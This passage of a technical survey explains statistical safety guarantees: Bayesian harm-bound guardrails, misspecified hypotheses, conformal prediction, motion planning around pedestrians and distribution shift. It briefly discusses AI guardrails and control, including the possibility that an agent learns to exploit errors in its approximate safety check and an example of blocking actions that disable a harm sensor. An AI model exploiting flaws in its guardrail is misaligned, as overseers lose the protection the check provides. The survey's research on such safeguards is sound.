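for all actions and all times at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. The chance here is over the data that the true hypothesis generates, so this is a frequentist guarantee computed from a posterior. The data need not be independent, and the agent's own actions may influence them.

Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler version for independent data from one distribution. It uses only the hypothesis with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm. After enough data, the harm under this hypothesis is at least as high as under the true hypothesis, but they don't establish how much data is enough.

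### The exploding bandit

With 1,024 equally likely hypotheses and δ = 0.05, α must be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. Even a hypothesis with a posterior probability of 1 in 20,000 can then block an action.

Bengio and colleagues tested the rule on a bandit of this size, a standard test problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, with unknown rewards. Each of the ten arms had a random subset of ten possible features, which the agent could see. A hidden list determined which features counted toward the reward, giving 2¹⁰ = 1,024 hypotheses. An arm's reward was the number of its features on the list plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. If a reward exceeded a fixed limit, the bandit exploded and the episode ended. The researchers set the limit at the best arm's mean reward, averaged over episodes, so seeking high rewards conflicted with safety.

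The experiment consisted of 10,000 episodes of at most 25 steps each. A guardrail rejected any arm whose estimated probability of explosion exceeded a threshold C. If it rejected all ten arms, the episode ended.

| What the guardrail checked | Result |
|---|---|
| Harm under the true hypothesis, which a real system would not know | Almost no explosions for small C, many at C = 0.1 |
| Average harm over the posterior | No explosions for small C, frequent ones for larger C |
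| Highest harm in the plausible set, α close to 0 | Almost every action rejected, with few explosions and little reward |
| Highest harm in the plausible set, α close to 1 | Few actions rejected, frequent explosions |
| Hypothesis with the highest posterior times harm | About as conservative as the plausible set with small α |

Many explosions occurred at C = 0.1 even with perfect knowledge of the risks, because 25 actions with a 10% risk each give a 93% chance of at least one explosion. With intermediate values of α, the plausible set did about as well as the posterior average, though sometimes with less reward and more explosions.

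A rough calculation shows why the guaranteed setting is so restrictive. The explosion limit is about 4.1. Before the first step, all 1,024 hypotheses are equally likely and the set contains all of them, including the one in which every feature adds to the reward. Under that hypothesis, an arm with three features has a 13% chance of exploding, so with C = 0.1 the guardrail rejects every arm with three or more features. In 57% of episodes, all ten arms have at least three features, so the episode ends before the agent acts.

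Learning is also slow compared with the length of an episode. If a rival hypothesis differs from the truth in one feature, each pull of an arm with that feature typically multiplies the odds in favour of the truth by 1.65. The rival falls below the cut-off after about 20 such pulls.

Bengio and colleagues also measured how often the bound held when the agent chose arms at random, with no guardrail and no explosions. The theorem guarantees a frequency of at least 1 − 1,024α, which is below zero once α exceeds about 0.001. For large α, the actual frequency was far higher than the guarantee. But for actions with a true harm probability of 50%, the estimate was usually too low when α was large, so the high overall frequency came from less dangerous actions.

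### Removing the truth

The bandit's 1,024 hypotheses always included the true one. The plant where one batch in fifty uses an impure ingredient shows what can happen when the true hypothesis is missing. Suppose half of the impure batches overheat and pure batches never do, so the probability of harm is 50% in 2% of contexts and zero in the rest. The engineer considers only two hypotheses, "every batch has a 1% chance of overheating" and "every batch has a 10% chance", and gives them equal prior weight.

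Overall, 1% of batches overheat. The average log-likelihood per batch is therefore

0.01 ln 0.01 + 0.99 ln 0.99 = −0.056 for the 1% hypothesis

0.01 ln 0.10 + 0.99 ln 0.90 = −0.127 for the 10% hypothesis

The difference of 0.071 accumulates with each batch. After 100 batches, the odds are typically about 1,250 to 1 in favour of the 1% hypothesis, and after 300 they are about two billion to one.

When the true distribution p is not among the hypotheses, the posterior typically concentrates on the hypothesis q nearest to p in relative entropy, Σ p(z) ln(p(z)/q(z)). Robert Berk proved a version of this result in 1966, and Kleijn and van der Vaart extended it in 2006 to models with infinitely many parameters. Bengio and colleagues note that their convergence theorem for independent data can be adapted in this way. But relative entropy is an average weighted by each case's probability under p,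 so the nearest hypothesis can be badly wrong in rare cases.

With δ = 0.05, the engineer would set α just below 0.025, and the 10% hypothesis would typically drop out of the set after about 50 batches. From then on, the guardrail's bound is 1% for every batch, which is right on average but fifty times too low for an impure batch. A smaller α doesn't solve the problem, since even the 10% hypothesis is five times too low for impure batches. The 1% hypothesis would also pass an overall calibration check.

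The theorem is still true, but its guarantee does not apply when the true hypothesis is missing. That hypothesis has a prior probability of zero, so no positive α is below δP(truth). The guardrail's output looks the same as when the guarantee applies.

A tiny prior weight would have avoided this. If the engineer had included the hypothesis "half of impure batches overheat, and pure batches never do" with a prior of one in a million, and the records showed which batches were impure, that hypothesis would typically become as probable as the 1% hypothesis after about 330 batches.

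If the true model has no prior weight, the posterior may never converge. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin when the only hypotheses with prior weight are that the probability of heads is p or 1 − p. The log odds between the two hypotheses follow a random walk. With p = 0.6, a typical imbalance between heads and tails after 10,000 tosses gives odds of around 10¹⁷ to 1 in favor of one hypothesis, and chance determines which one. If the tosses continue forever, the posterior will switch infinitely often between near-certainty in one hypothesis and in the other.

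Another of their examples compares two hypotheses about what the data show. Under the first, they show whether harm occurred, and under the second, only whether a sensor recorded it. As long as the sensor works, both hypotheses predict the same data, so more data cannot change the odds between them. If the sensor fails, the data favour the wrong hypothesis. With a small enough α, both hypotheses stay in the set until the first failure. The guardrail can then block an action that would disable the sensor, provided the first hypothesis counts that as harm.

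### Making the set large enough

The most direct remedy is to use a set of models so broad that it must include the true one. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, take this approach with a system called the Scientist AI. They plan to train it to approximate the posterior probabilities of statements about the world, without rewarding it for the consequences of its answers. They assume that at least one of its possible causal models is correct, because the models can use natural language, mathematics and computer code of any length, which should be enough to express every known scientific model.

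Using such a wide set of hypotheses gives the true model a very small prior. The prior falls exponentially with description length. If each extra bit halves it, a model that takes 1,000 bits to write down, or about 125 characters of text, has a prior of around 10⁻³⁰¹. To keep that model in the plausible set with δ = 0.05, α would have to be below 5 × 10⁻³⁰³. Many wrong hypotheses would also stay in the plausible set, and some of them would count harmless actions as harmful. The wide set of hypotheses protects against omitting the true model, but it makes the bandit's excessive caution much worse.

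The 2026 paper's guardrail compares the posterior probability of harm if the system releases an answer with the probability if it withholds the answer, rather than using the plausible-set bound. It blocks the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm too much. The main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, one that would cause too much harm despite the guardrail. This chance is at most C × R, where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones with a similar training loss, and C limits how much training can increase that share. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither number can be computed directly.

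They expect R to be small because serious harm would usually take many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 critical turns for each of 100 users for serious harm to occur. If each mistake had a probability of 1% and all were independent, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They give this figure only to indicate scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

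A missing hypothesis is a different kind of failure, because one omission in the plant produces the same underestimate for every impure batch without any coordination. The theorem doesn't cover this, since it measures harm under the ideal posterior, not the true distribution. A predictor that gives every impure batch a 1% risk would match the posterior exactly. The paper states this limit and treats whether the posterior accounts for the relevant hazards as a separate question.

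### Adding an error allowance

An engineer who suspects that every available model is slightly wrong can add a margin for the error. Bogunovic and Krause (2021), in *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, do this for Gaussian processes. They assume that some function with a norm of at most B stays within ε of the true function at every input. The true function may have a much larger norm or lie outside the kernel's space altogether. After about t readings, they replace the multiplier β with

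β + ε√t / √λ

The extra term, which multiplies σ, accounts for the bias that model error can introduce into the posterior mean. For the tank, with λ = 0.01 and an ε of 0.05, or 0.5 °C, the term is 0.5 after one reading and 5 after 100. If the engineer took all t readings at one setting, σ at that setting is about √(λ/t), so the interval widens by only about ε on each side. At a setting where σ is still 0.5 after 100 readings elsewhere, the interval widens by 2.5, or 25 °C, on each side. The interval covers the approximating function, so a safety bound for the true function needs a further ε.

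Bogunovic and Krause look for good settings and measure success by regret, the total shortfall from the best setting over T rounds. They show that regret proportional to εT is unavoidable in general, and they give an algorithm that achieves nearly the same rates without knowing ε. But low total regret doesn't rule out a single disastrous trial, so an engineer who needs a safety bound still has to supply ε.

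In the plant example, the bound depends heavily on how the engineer measures the error. The 1% hypothesis is wrong by one percentage point for pure batches and by 49 for impure ones, and its average error is about two points. Adding the average error gives a bound of 3%, which is far too low for impure batches. Adding the largest error gives a bound of 50% for every batch, which would shut down the plant.

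More recent allowances have the same difficulty. *Harnessing Large Language Models to Compile Task-Relevant Context into Bayesian Optimisation* (Yu, Roy and colleagues, 2026) studies optimisers in which a language model writes the statistical model from documents and instructions. Its bound on the average regret per round includes the term Δ√κ, where Δ is the largest possible regret in one round and κ is the average relative entropy between the belief the information justifies and the belief the written model gives. With κ = 0.01, the term is 10% of Δ, and it vanishes only if κ does. To calculate κ, the engineer would need the correct belief, which the language model was supposed to supply.

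*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), a paper on agents that accept human correction, bounds the probability of a bad outcome by (ε_ctrl + 4ε_model)/Δ₁. ε_model limits the error of the learned objective, ε_ctrl allows for imperfect planning, and Δ₁ is the loss the bad outcome causes. If Δ₁ = 1, a model error of 0.01 adds four percentage points to the bound. The limit on model error must hold for every possible history, including those nobody has observed.

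### Tempering the posterior

Another response is to learn more slowly from the data. A tempered posterior raises the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1:

P(hypothesis | data) ∝ P(hypothesis) · P(data | hypothesis)^η

With η = 0.1, ten batches count as much as one would without tempering. The 10% hypothesis would then stay in the plant's plausible set for about 500 batches instead of 50. If the truth is in the set, the supermartingale argument still works, so tempering makes the guardrail more cautious without invalidating the bound.

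Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, use tempering against a different failure. They simulated a linear regression in which the model assumed constant noise but the noise in the data varied. As the sample grew, the ordinary posterior moved to more and more complex models and did not settle on the best available one. Their remedy, choosing η from the data, worked well in their simulations.

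Tempering can therefore help the posterior concentrate on the nearest model. In the plant, however, the ordinary posterior already concentrates on that model, which assigns impure batches a 1% risk. Tempering with any fixed η above zero produces the same result more slowly.

### Confidence sets that allow a wrong prior

Neiswanger and Ramdas (2020), in *Uncertainty quantification using martingales for misspecified Gaussian processes*, use almost the same argument as the harm bound, but they don't need the prior to give the truth any weight. For each candidate function f, they compute

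R(f) = the average of L(g)/L(f) over functions g drawn from the prior

where L is the likelihood of the readings. When the prior gives f positive weight, R(f) is its prior probability divided by its posterior probability. For the true function, R starts at 1 and stays the same on average, so by Ville's inequality it has a chance of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ. The engineer keeps every f for which R(f) is below 1/δ, and this set contains the whole true function at all times with probability at least 1 − δ.

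For a list of hypotheses, the rule keeps each one whose posterior is more than δ times its prior. The engineer can then choose a cut-off without knowing P(truth), but unlikely hypotheses stay in the set until the data make them sufficiently less likely.

Neiswanger and Ramdas illustrate the method with a function drawn from one Gaussian process and intervals computed from a second Gaussian process with the wrong settings. The standard intervals were narrow and wrong after three readings, and still wrong after 60. The new intervals were very wide at first and narrowed with more readings. The example covers only one function, but the guarantee behind the wider intervals doesn't depend on it. If the prior is correct, the standard intervals are narrower than the new ones.

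The method can handle the plant, since the same proof works for yes-or-no outcomes. Suppose the prior still covers only the two original hypotheses, but the candidates include every pair of overheating rates, one for pure batches and one for impure batches. In the long run, the set contains rates of up to 4.2% for pure batches and up to 99.6% for impure ones. A guardrail with a limit of 5% would correctly allow the pure batches and block the impure ones. More data would not narrow these ranges much further, because the prior never gets any closer to the truth.

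This is the best remedy when the prior is wrong but the candidates include the truth. It still requires a correct noise model. When the unknown is a function, the engineer must also limit its complexity, for example by bounding its norm or slope. If nobody recorded which batches were impure, the candidates could not include separate rates, and the bound would fail as before. Neiswanger and Ramdas write that inference is "essentially impossible" when both the prior and the noise model are arbitrarily wrong.

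### Open problems and objections

Bengio and colleagues list six open problems, some of which are about computation. A practical system would have to approximate the posterior, probably with a neural network, and search it for the most alarming plausible hypothesis before each action. The approximation will contain errors, which an agent might learn to exploit. Other problems are about usefulness, such as how to limit excessive caution and how to turn an ordinary-language description of harm into something with a probability.

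The problem most relevant to a missing true model is that a full theory of the world is too large to handle. One suggestion is to base bounds on partial explanations, like the stories people tell about what could go wrong. This might remove the need for a single hypothesis that models everything correctly. An engineer could then add the explanation "impure ingredients cause overheating" without a complete model of the plant, but a person or a machine would still have to think of that explanation.

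The 2026 paper partly addresses this. Its design represents harm as a statement in natural language and includes an "Explainer" that proposes small sets of relevant statements for each question. These are requirements for a future system, supported by mathematical arguments but no experiments. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) is also a research agenda. It proposes that agents learn world models that a verifier can analyse, and cites work in which researchers measured the error of a learned model. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design as a research area but describes world models with formal guarantees as still challenging to construct.

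The main objection to the programme is that the world may be too complex for anyone to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model should include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee weakens when the model is unreliable. For example, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a policy proved safe in the model is safe in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. But the engineer must know ε to calculate this bound, and the plant's posterior contained no sign that its model was wrong. For human behaviour, they suggest a more robust approach, where the model specifies a set of possible behaviours without probabilities and the verifier checks all of them. This protects against wrong probabilities within the set, but not against behaviour outside it.

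They also argue that an AI system can be seriously dangerous only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, which would show that accurate world models are possible. This may be true of deliberate plans, but accidents can happen without anyone having an accurate model. And even if such a model is possible, the engineers may not have it when they need the guarantee.

Their most convincing reply is that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. At level 3, for example, a chemist who audited the plant's two hypotheses could ask why neither includes the purity of the ingredients.

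## Conformal prediction: coverage without a correct model

The Bayesian harm bound holds only if the true hypothesis is among those considered, and the Gaussian process bounds hold only if the norm bound is valid. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators developed from the 1990s onwards, requires neither condition. It takes the predictions of any model and adds a margin based on that model's past errors. However, its guarantee holds only on average over cases, and a safety engineer may care most about rare cases that hardly affect the average.

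### The algorithm

The usual version, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

1. Divide the past cases into two parts and fit any model f to the first part.
2. For each of the n cases in the second part, the calibration cases, compute a score that is larger when the prediction is worse. A common choice is the absolute error |y − f(x)|.
3. Choose a miss rate α. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one with rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call it q.
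4. For a new case x, form the set of all outcomes y whose score would be at most q. With the absolute error as the score, this is the interval f(x) ± q.

Suppose the model's errors on the engineer's nine calibration batches were 0.3, 0.4, 0.7, 1.1, 1.2, 1.6, 2.0, 2.7 and 4.1 °C. For α = 0.2 the rank is ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8, so q is 2.7 °C. If the model predicts that the next batch will peak at 68 °C, the interval runs from 65.3 to 70.7 °C.

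Angelopoulos and colleagues call the choice of score the most important decision in using the method. An engineer concerned only with overheating can use the overshoot, y − f(x), which gives an upper limit but no lower one. Another option is to divide each error by a second model's estimate of its typical size. If errors are typically 0.5 °C at low heater settings and 4 °C at high ones, and q is 2, the interval is ±1 °C at low settings and ±8 °C at high ones.

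### Why the model does not have to be right

The proof only uses the ranks of the scores. Add the new case's score, which nobody knows yet, to the n calibration scores. If the n + 1 cases are exchangeable, so are their scores, because the engineer fitted the model on other data. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1, assuming there are no ties. The interval contains the new outcome exactly when the new score is at most q, which happens exactly when its rank is at most k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. Therefore

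P(the set contains the new outcome) = k/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − α

In the example, this is 8/10. Ties can only raise the coverage, and without ties it exceeds 1 − α by less than 1/(n + 1).

This argument doesn't require f to be accurate, so a poor model only widens the interval. If a software bug made every prediction 20 °C too low, the absolute errors would be around 20 °C, and so would q. With the overshoot as the score, the bug wouldn't change the bound, because the margin would grow by exactly the 20 °C missing from the prediction.

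A good model therefore makes the sets smaller but no more valid. Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026) show in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* that, among all methods that are valid for every exchangeable distribution, a conformal method with the score 1/p(y | x) gives the smallest sets on average. Here p is the true probability density of the outcome y given the features x. Nobody knows p, but the closer a model gets to it, the closer the sets get to this minimum size.

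### What one calibration set delivers

The probability in the proof is taken over the random draw of both the calibration cases and the new case. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024) show how to test such a guarantee in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, a survey for control engineers. Their example is a robot that has to reach two places it knows only through noisy sensors. They repeated the experiment 500 times, each time with a new calibration set and one new test case. With a target of 95%, coverage was 96.3% for calibration sets of 100 cases, 94.7% for 500 and 95.7% for 1,000, all within the range expected by chance.

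An engineer with only one calibration set gets a fixed coverage that may be above or below 1 − α, as in the earlier example with 99 batches. We can see how coverage varies between calibration sets by replacing each calibration score with the share of future scores that will fall below it. If the cases are independent and the scores continuous, these shares are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, whatever the model and the plant. The coverage is the k-th smallest of the n shares, so it has a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution.

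With n = 1,000 and α = 0.1, k is 901 and the distribution is Beta(901, 100). Its mean is 90.0% and its standard deviation is 0.95 percentage points, so most calibration sets give coverage between 88% and 92%. In 48% of calibration sets, coverage is below the 90% the engineer asked for. With only 100 calibration cases, the standard deviation is about three points.

For coverage of at least 1 − α with confidence 1 − δ over the calibration set, a method due to Vovk simply takes a higher rank, replacing the level 1 − α in step 3 by

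1 − α + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

For n = 1,000, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the square root is 0.048, so q is the 949th score instead of the 901st. This formula is conservative because it comes from a general inequality. With independent cases and continuous scores, the Beta distribution shows that the 922nd score is enough. Either way, the extra confidence requires a score ranked only a little higher at this risk level.

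### Small risks need large samples

The rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ has to be at most n, or there is no score to take and the interval becomes infinite. This requires

n ≥ (1 − α)/α

For α = 0.1, nine cases are enough. For α = 0.001, the engineer needs at least 999, which takes almost three years at one batch a day. A risk of one in a million would require 999,999 batches, or more than 2,700 years. The version with 99% confidence over the calibration set needs 4,603 cases for α = 0.001.

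At the minimum sample size, q is the largest score, so one unusual batch or faulty reading determines the whole margin. A Gaussian process can give a one-in-a-million bound after ten readings, but only because it assumes the shape of the distribution far beyond the data. Conformal prediction makes no such assumption, so it gives no useful bound on events rarer than about one in n.

### Average coverage and the dangerous cases

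Marginal coverage can hide frequent misses in a small group, as it did for the plant's impure batches. Intervals with 95% coverage can miss every case in a group that makes up 4% of the total, if they cover 99% of the rest.

This is a real risk in safety work. The method sets q so that about a share α of the calibration scores, the largest ones, lies above it. Suppose the cooling pump is failing in 4% of batches, and the model, which has no information about the pump, underestimates their peaks by 15 °C. These batches will have the largest errors, so with α = 0.05 nearly all of their scores will be above q. The engineer gets a narrow interval that works well for ordinary batches but fails for the ones that overheat.

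Adjusting the scores for the typical size of the error can help if the second model correctly identifies which cases are hard to predict. That again depends on having a good model, and the guarantee still holds only on average.

### Why no method can cover every case

The engineer would prefer conditional coverage, meaning at least 95% coverage at every heater setting x. Vovk in 2012 and Lei and Wasserman in 2014 proved that when x varies continuously, any method that guarantees this for all distributions must give intervals of infinite expected width at almost every setting.

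The proof compares two plants whose data are almost always indistinguishable. Suppose a method makes this promise, and the engineer has 1,000 past batches. Around some setting x, choose a range of settings so narrow that only one batch in a million falls within it. Imagine a second plant that is identical except that every batch in this range peaks at 500 °C. With probability 99.9%, none of the second plant's 1,000 batches falls in the range, so the data do not show the difference. The promise applies to the second plant too, so its interval at x must include 500 °C at least 95% of the time. The first plant's interval at x must then include 500 °C at least 94.9% of the time.

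The same argument works for 5,000 °C or any other value, so the interval includes each temperature with probability at least 94.9%. The interval's expected width is the sum of these probabilities over all temperatures, which is infinite. A method can still meet the guarantee by returning every temperature 95% of the time, chosen at random, and no temperature otherwise, but the engineer learns nothing from that.

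Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, asked whether a method could keep a weaker promise of 95% coverage within every group that makes up at least a share γ of all cases, so that only rarer groups could get bad predictions. An easy way to achieve this is to lower the overall miss rate to αγ. Even if all the misses fall in one group of size γ, its miss rate is then at most αγ/γ = α. With α = 0.05 and γ = 0.1, the engineer needs 99.5% marginal coverage. They prove that no method can do essentially better than this, so the intervals must be very wide. For the plant in which one batch in fifty uses an impure ingredient, limiting the miss rate to 1% in every group of that size means an overall miss rate of 0.02%, which takes at least 4,999 calibration batches.

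These results apply to methods that assume nothing about the distribution. In ordinary linear regression with normal noise of constant size, the textbook prediction interval has exactly the stated coverage at every x, as Tibshirani and colleagues point out. This is possible because the model connects the settings, so readings at one setting carry information about the others, though that information is wrong if the model is wrong. Assuming that the distribution changes smoothly with x also allows approximate conditional coverage as the data grow, but the engineer then has to justify the smoothness, as with a slope limit or a norm bound.

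### Coverage by group and by region

Some intermediate guarantees are possible without a model. The simplest comes from fixing a list of groups in advance and running the algorithm separately on each one. If the engineer records which batches are impure, the impure ones get their own margin and guarantee. But 1,000 calibration batches include only about 20 impure ones, which is enough to support a miss rate of 5% but not 1%. The engineer must also know each batch's group before it starts, and a group left off the list gets no guarantee of its own.

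*Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (Lee and Ren, 2025) reviews several ways to go further. Gibbs and colleagues guarantee coverage within each of a finite list of groups that may overlap, such as "impure" and "high heater setting". Hore and Barber shift the new case slightly at random and guarantee coverage given the shifted case, which gives approximate guarantees near the real one.

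Lee and Ren's own method treats the miss rate as a function of x, averages it over a neighbourhood of each point, and limits the size of the resulting function, mainly its root mean square. An average miss rate of 5% allows 10% of cases to have a local miss rate of 50%, while a root mean square of 5% allows this for only 1% of cases. At most 0.25% of cases could have a local miss rate of 100%, compared with 5% under marginal coverage. The guarantee is exact for finite samples and any distribution. In their experiments, the sets were about the same size as ordinary conformal sets when those already worked well everywhere. Averaging over neighbourhoods makes the guarantee possible, but it can also hide a very narrow region with a high miss rate.

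In control, the natural groups are regions of the system's state. In *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025) study vehicles in which a neural network estimates the position from sensor readings. The error often depends on the state, for example because camera images blur at high speed. The researchers divide the states into M regions and find the largest error within each region for each past run. They then use conformal prediction to compute an error bound for each region with miss rate α/M. By Boole's inequality, all the bounds hold over the whole run with probability at least 1 − α. A verification program then computes every state the vehicle could reach if the errors stay within these bounds.

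Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, extend the method to regions in several dimensions and let the miss rate differ between regions. They tested it on Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a weak car must climb a hill, and on a one-tenth-scale racing car with a laser scanner. In both, the computed sets of reachable states were much smaller than with bounds that depend only on time. Smaller sets make it easier to prove the vehicle avoids unsafe states.

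However, the narrower bounds lack conditional coverage. The method limits the joint probability that the vehicle enters a region and the error there exceeds the region's bound. With α = 5% and five regions, that limit is 1% per region. If the vehicle enters a region in fewer than 1% of runs, the bound there could fail on every visit. An emergency manoeuvre at the edge of the track might fall in such a region.

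### Planning around pedestrians

The best-known use of conformal prediction in control is avoiding other moving agents. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) considers a vehicle with known dynamics moving among pedestrians whose future paths are unknown. A neural network predicts the pedestrians' future positions from their past ones.

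A pedestrian's position at one moment depends on their position the moment before, so the moments of a single walk are not exchangeable. The engineer therefore treats each whole walk as one case. For every future step, the engineer compares the predicted and actual positions in the calibration walks and uses conformal prediction to find a radius C. The pedestrian is then within C of the predicted position with the required probability.

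The vehicle has to stay at least a distance ε from every pedestrian. At each step, the planner looks for the cheapest route that keeps at least ε + C from every predicted position, carries out the first move, and plans again with new predictions. When the prediction holds, the triangle inequality gives

distance to pedestrian ≥ distance to prediction − prediction error ≥ (ε + C) − C = ε

The planner replans at every step, so the proof uses only the predictions one step ahead. Predictions further ahead help the vehicle avoid situations with no safe route out.

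For a run of T steps to be safe with probability 1 − α, all T predictions have to hold. Lindemann and colleagues use Boole's inequality and give each step a miss rate of α/T. With α = 0.05 and T = 20, this is 0.25% per step, so they need at least 399 calibration walks instead of 19. The radius also grows, because it now comes from a higher quantile of the errors.

Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, avoid dividing α. They give each walk a single score, the largest of its weighted errors over all steps:

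R = max(w₁R₁, …, w_T R_T)

Here Rₜ is the error at step t. Applying conformal prediction once gives a limit q for R, and q/wₜ is the radius at step t. All the radii hold simultaneously with probability 1 − α. Errors grow with time, so without the weights, the last step's error would usually determine R, and the first step would get a radius far bigger than necessary. An optimisation program chooses the weights on a separate set of walks, because choosing them on the calibration walks would make those walks different from the new one.

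They compared the two methods in 100 trials each on simulated pedestrians and on the altitude of a simulated F-16 fighter jet. The table gives the share of paths that stayed entirely within the regions. The target was 95%.

| Test | Miss rate α/T at each step | One weighted maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians, 20 steps | 99.45% | 95.58% |
| F-16 altitude, 25 steps | 99.3% | 95.3% |

The second method came closer to its target and gave smaller regions. The difference in size was larger for the pedestrians because the pedestrian errors had a longer tail, which widened the gap between the 95% and 99.75% points. Smaller regions matter because a planner surrounded by large ones may find no route, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem.

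### The experiment at the intersection

Lindemann and colleagues tested their original method, with separate radii for each step, in two simulations. The first used 2,000 calibration walks with three pedestrians, α = 0.05 and T = 20. Of 500 test cases, 498 stayed within all their regions, well above the 475 or so that would match the target. Replanning at every step, rather than planning once at the start, lowered the average speed penalty from 414 to 367, because predictions made at the start become inaccurate and need large margins.

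The second simulation put a self-driving car at an intersection with four pedestrians in the CARLA driving simulator. The experiment used 1,000 recorded trajectories to train the predictor, 1,500 for calibration and 100 for testing. The car violated the safety distance in one of the 100 test runs. The paper presents this as confirmation of the theorem, which allows a failure probability of 5%.

But the planner in this test differed from the one in the theorem in three ways. First, the radii used α/30 because calibration data were limited, even though the runs lasted 60 steps. Boole's inequality would therefore guarantee only that the probability of failure over a whole run is at most 10%. Second, for each number of steps ahead, the planner used the smallest radius from any time in the run. Third, Lindemann and colleagues let the planner relax the distance requirement when the planning problem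 had no solution. The theorem doesn't cover these changes, so the good result is evidence about this planner rather than about the guarantee.

One failure in 100 runs is also limited evidence, since the true failure rate could be as high as 4.7% at 95% confidence. That is still below 5%, and the two departures that shrank the margins evidently did little harm here. Engineers often have to make such changes to get a planner working, but each one needs its own justification for the certificate to remain valid. *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (2025) is one of the more recent papers that build conformal regions into motion planners.

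### From a covered prediction to a safe action

The conformal prediction guarantee covers only the pedestrians' positions. The theorem that the car is safe also assumes that the car moves exactly as its model predicts and that the planner finds an acceptable route at every step. In CARLA, the simulated car did not match the planner's simple model, so a pedestrian could stay inside the predicted circle and still be hit because the car braked late.

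A missed prediction can also be harmless, as when a pedestrian leaves the circle on the side away from the car. Only some misses lead to a collision, so the collision rate can be far below α. The coverage of the predictions and the safety of the runs therefore need separate measurements.

A larger difficulty is that the selection effect described earlier for Gaussian processes also affects conformal intervals. Suppose 20 heater settings would all take the liquid to 76 °C, one degree above the 75 °C limit. The model's errors at these settings are independent and normal, with a standard deviation of 2 °C, so an upper limit with 95% coverage is the prediction plus 3.3 °C. At any one setting, this upper limit has a 1.6% chance of falling below 75 °C. But an engineer who searches all 20 for a setting that looks safe has a 28% chance of finding at least one, and using it will overheat the batch.

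The pedestrian planner avoids this problem because its regions predict the pedestrians' movements, which the car does not choose. If the regions hold for a run, they hold for every route the car might take, so the planner can search any number of routes. This requires the pedestrians to walk the same way whatever the car does, which Lindemann and colleagues explicitly assume but expect to be only approximately true. If pedestrians react to the car, the planner's choices change how they walk, and the old walks are no longer exchangeable with the new one. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) and *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) both address this by updating the planner and its regions in turn.

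## Distribution shift, including shift the system causes

Conformal prediction works even with a poor model, but only if old and new cases are exchangeable, which often fails in practice because conditions change. In *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) set conformal thresholds for detecting failures in two-armed robots. They warn that new surroundings, different operators, worn hardware and drifting sensors shift the data, so the guarantee does not strictly hold once the robots are deployed. A system can also cause the shift itself, by changing how the people around it behave or by choosing the actions whose risk it underestimates.

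### How much coverage a shift can cost

Let P be the distribution of the calibration cases and Q the distribution of the cases encountered in use. Their total variation distance ρ is the largest difference between any event's probability under P and its probability under Q. If one batch in ten changes arbitrarily and the rest stay the same, ρ is at most 0.1.

Once the engineer has a calibration set, the margin q is a fixed number, and "the new score is at most q" is an event. By the definition of ρ,

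Q(score ≤ q) ≥ P(score ≤ q) − ρ

Averaged over calibration sets, the first term on the right is at least 1 − α, which is the ordinary conformal guarantee. Therefore

coverage in use ≥ 1 − α − ρ

With a 95% target and ρ = 0.1, coverage can fall to 85%, so the miss rate can triple. This worst case occurs when the margin covered every changed batch before the shift and covers none of them after it. The possible loss of coverage is the same for every target, so the miss rate can grow by a larger factor when the target is stricter. With ρ = 0.01, a 99.9% guarantee falls to 98.9%, which allows eleven times the promised miss rate.

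Most shifts raise the miss rate by less than the worst case. Suppose the model's errors on the tank are normal with a standard deviation of 2 °C, so a margin of 3.3 °C gives a 5% miss rate. If an ageing heater adds 0.5 °C to every peak, ρ is about 0.10, but the miss rate rises only to 8.2%.

The engineer cannot find ρ from the calibration data, because those data all come from P and do not depend on Q. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, state that nobody can know the size of the shift without prior knowledge. A few cases from the new conditions help only a little. If none of the first 50 summer batches exceeds the margin, the summer miss rate could still be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence.

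### Reweighting the calibration cases

Sometimes the engineer knows how the mix of cases has changed. Ryan Tibshirani and co-workers showed in 2019 how to use this knowledge by weighting each calibration case by its density ratio. This ratio is how common such cases are in use divided by how common they were in calibration.

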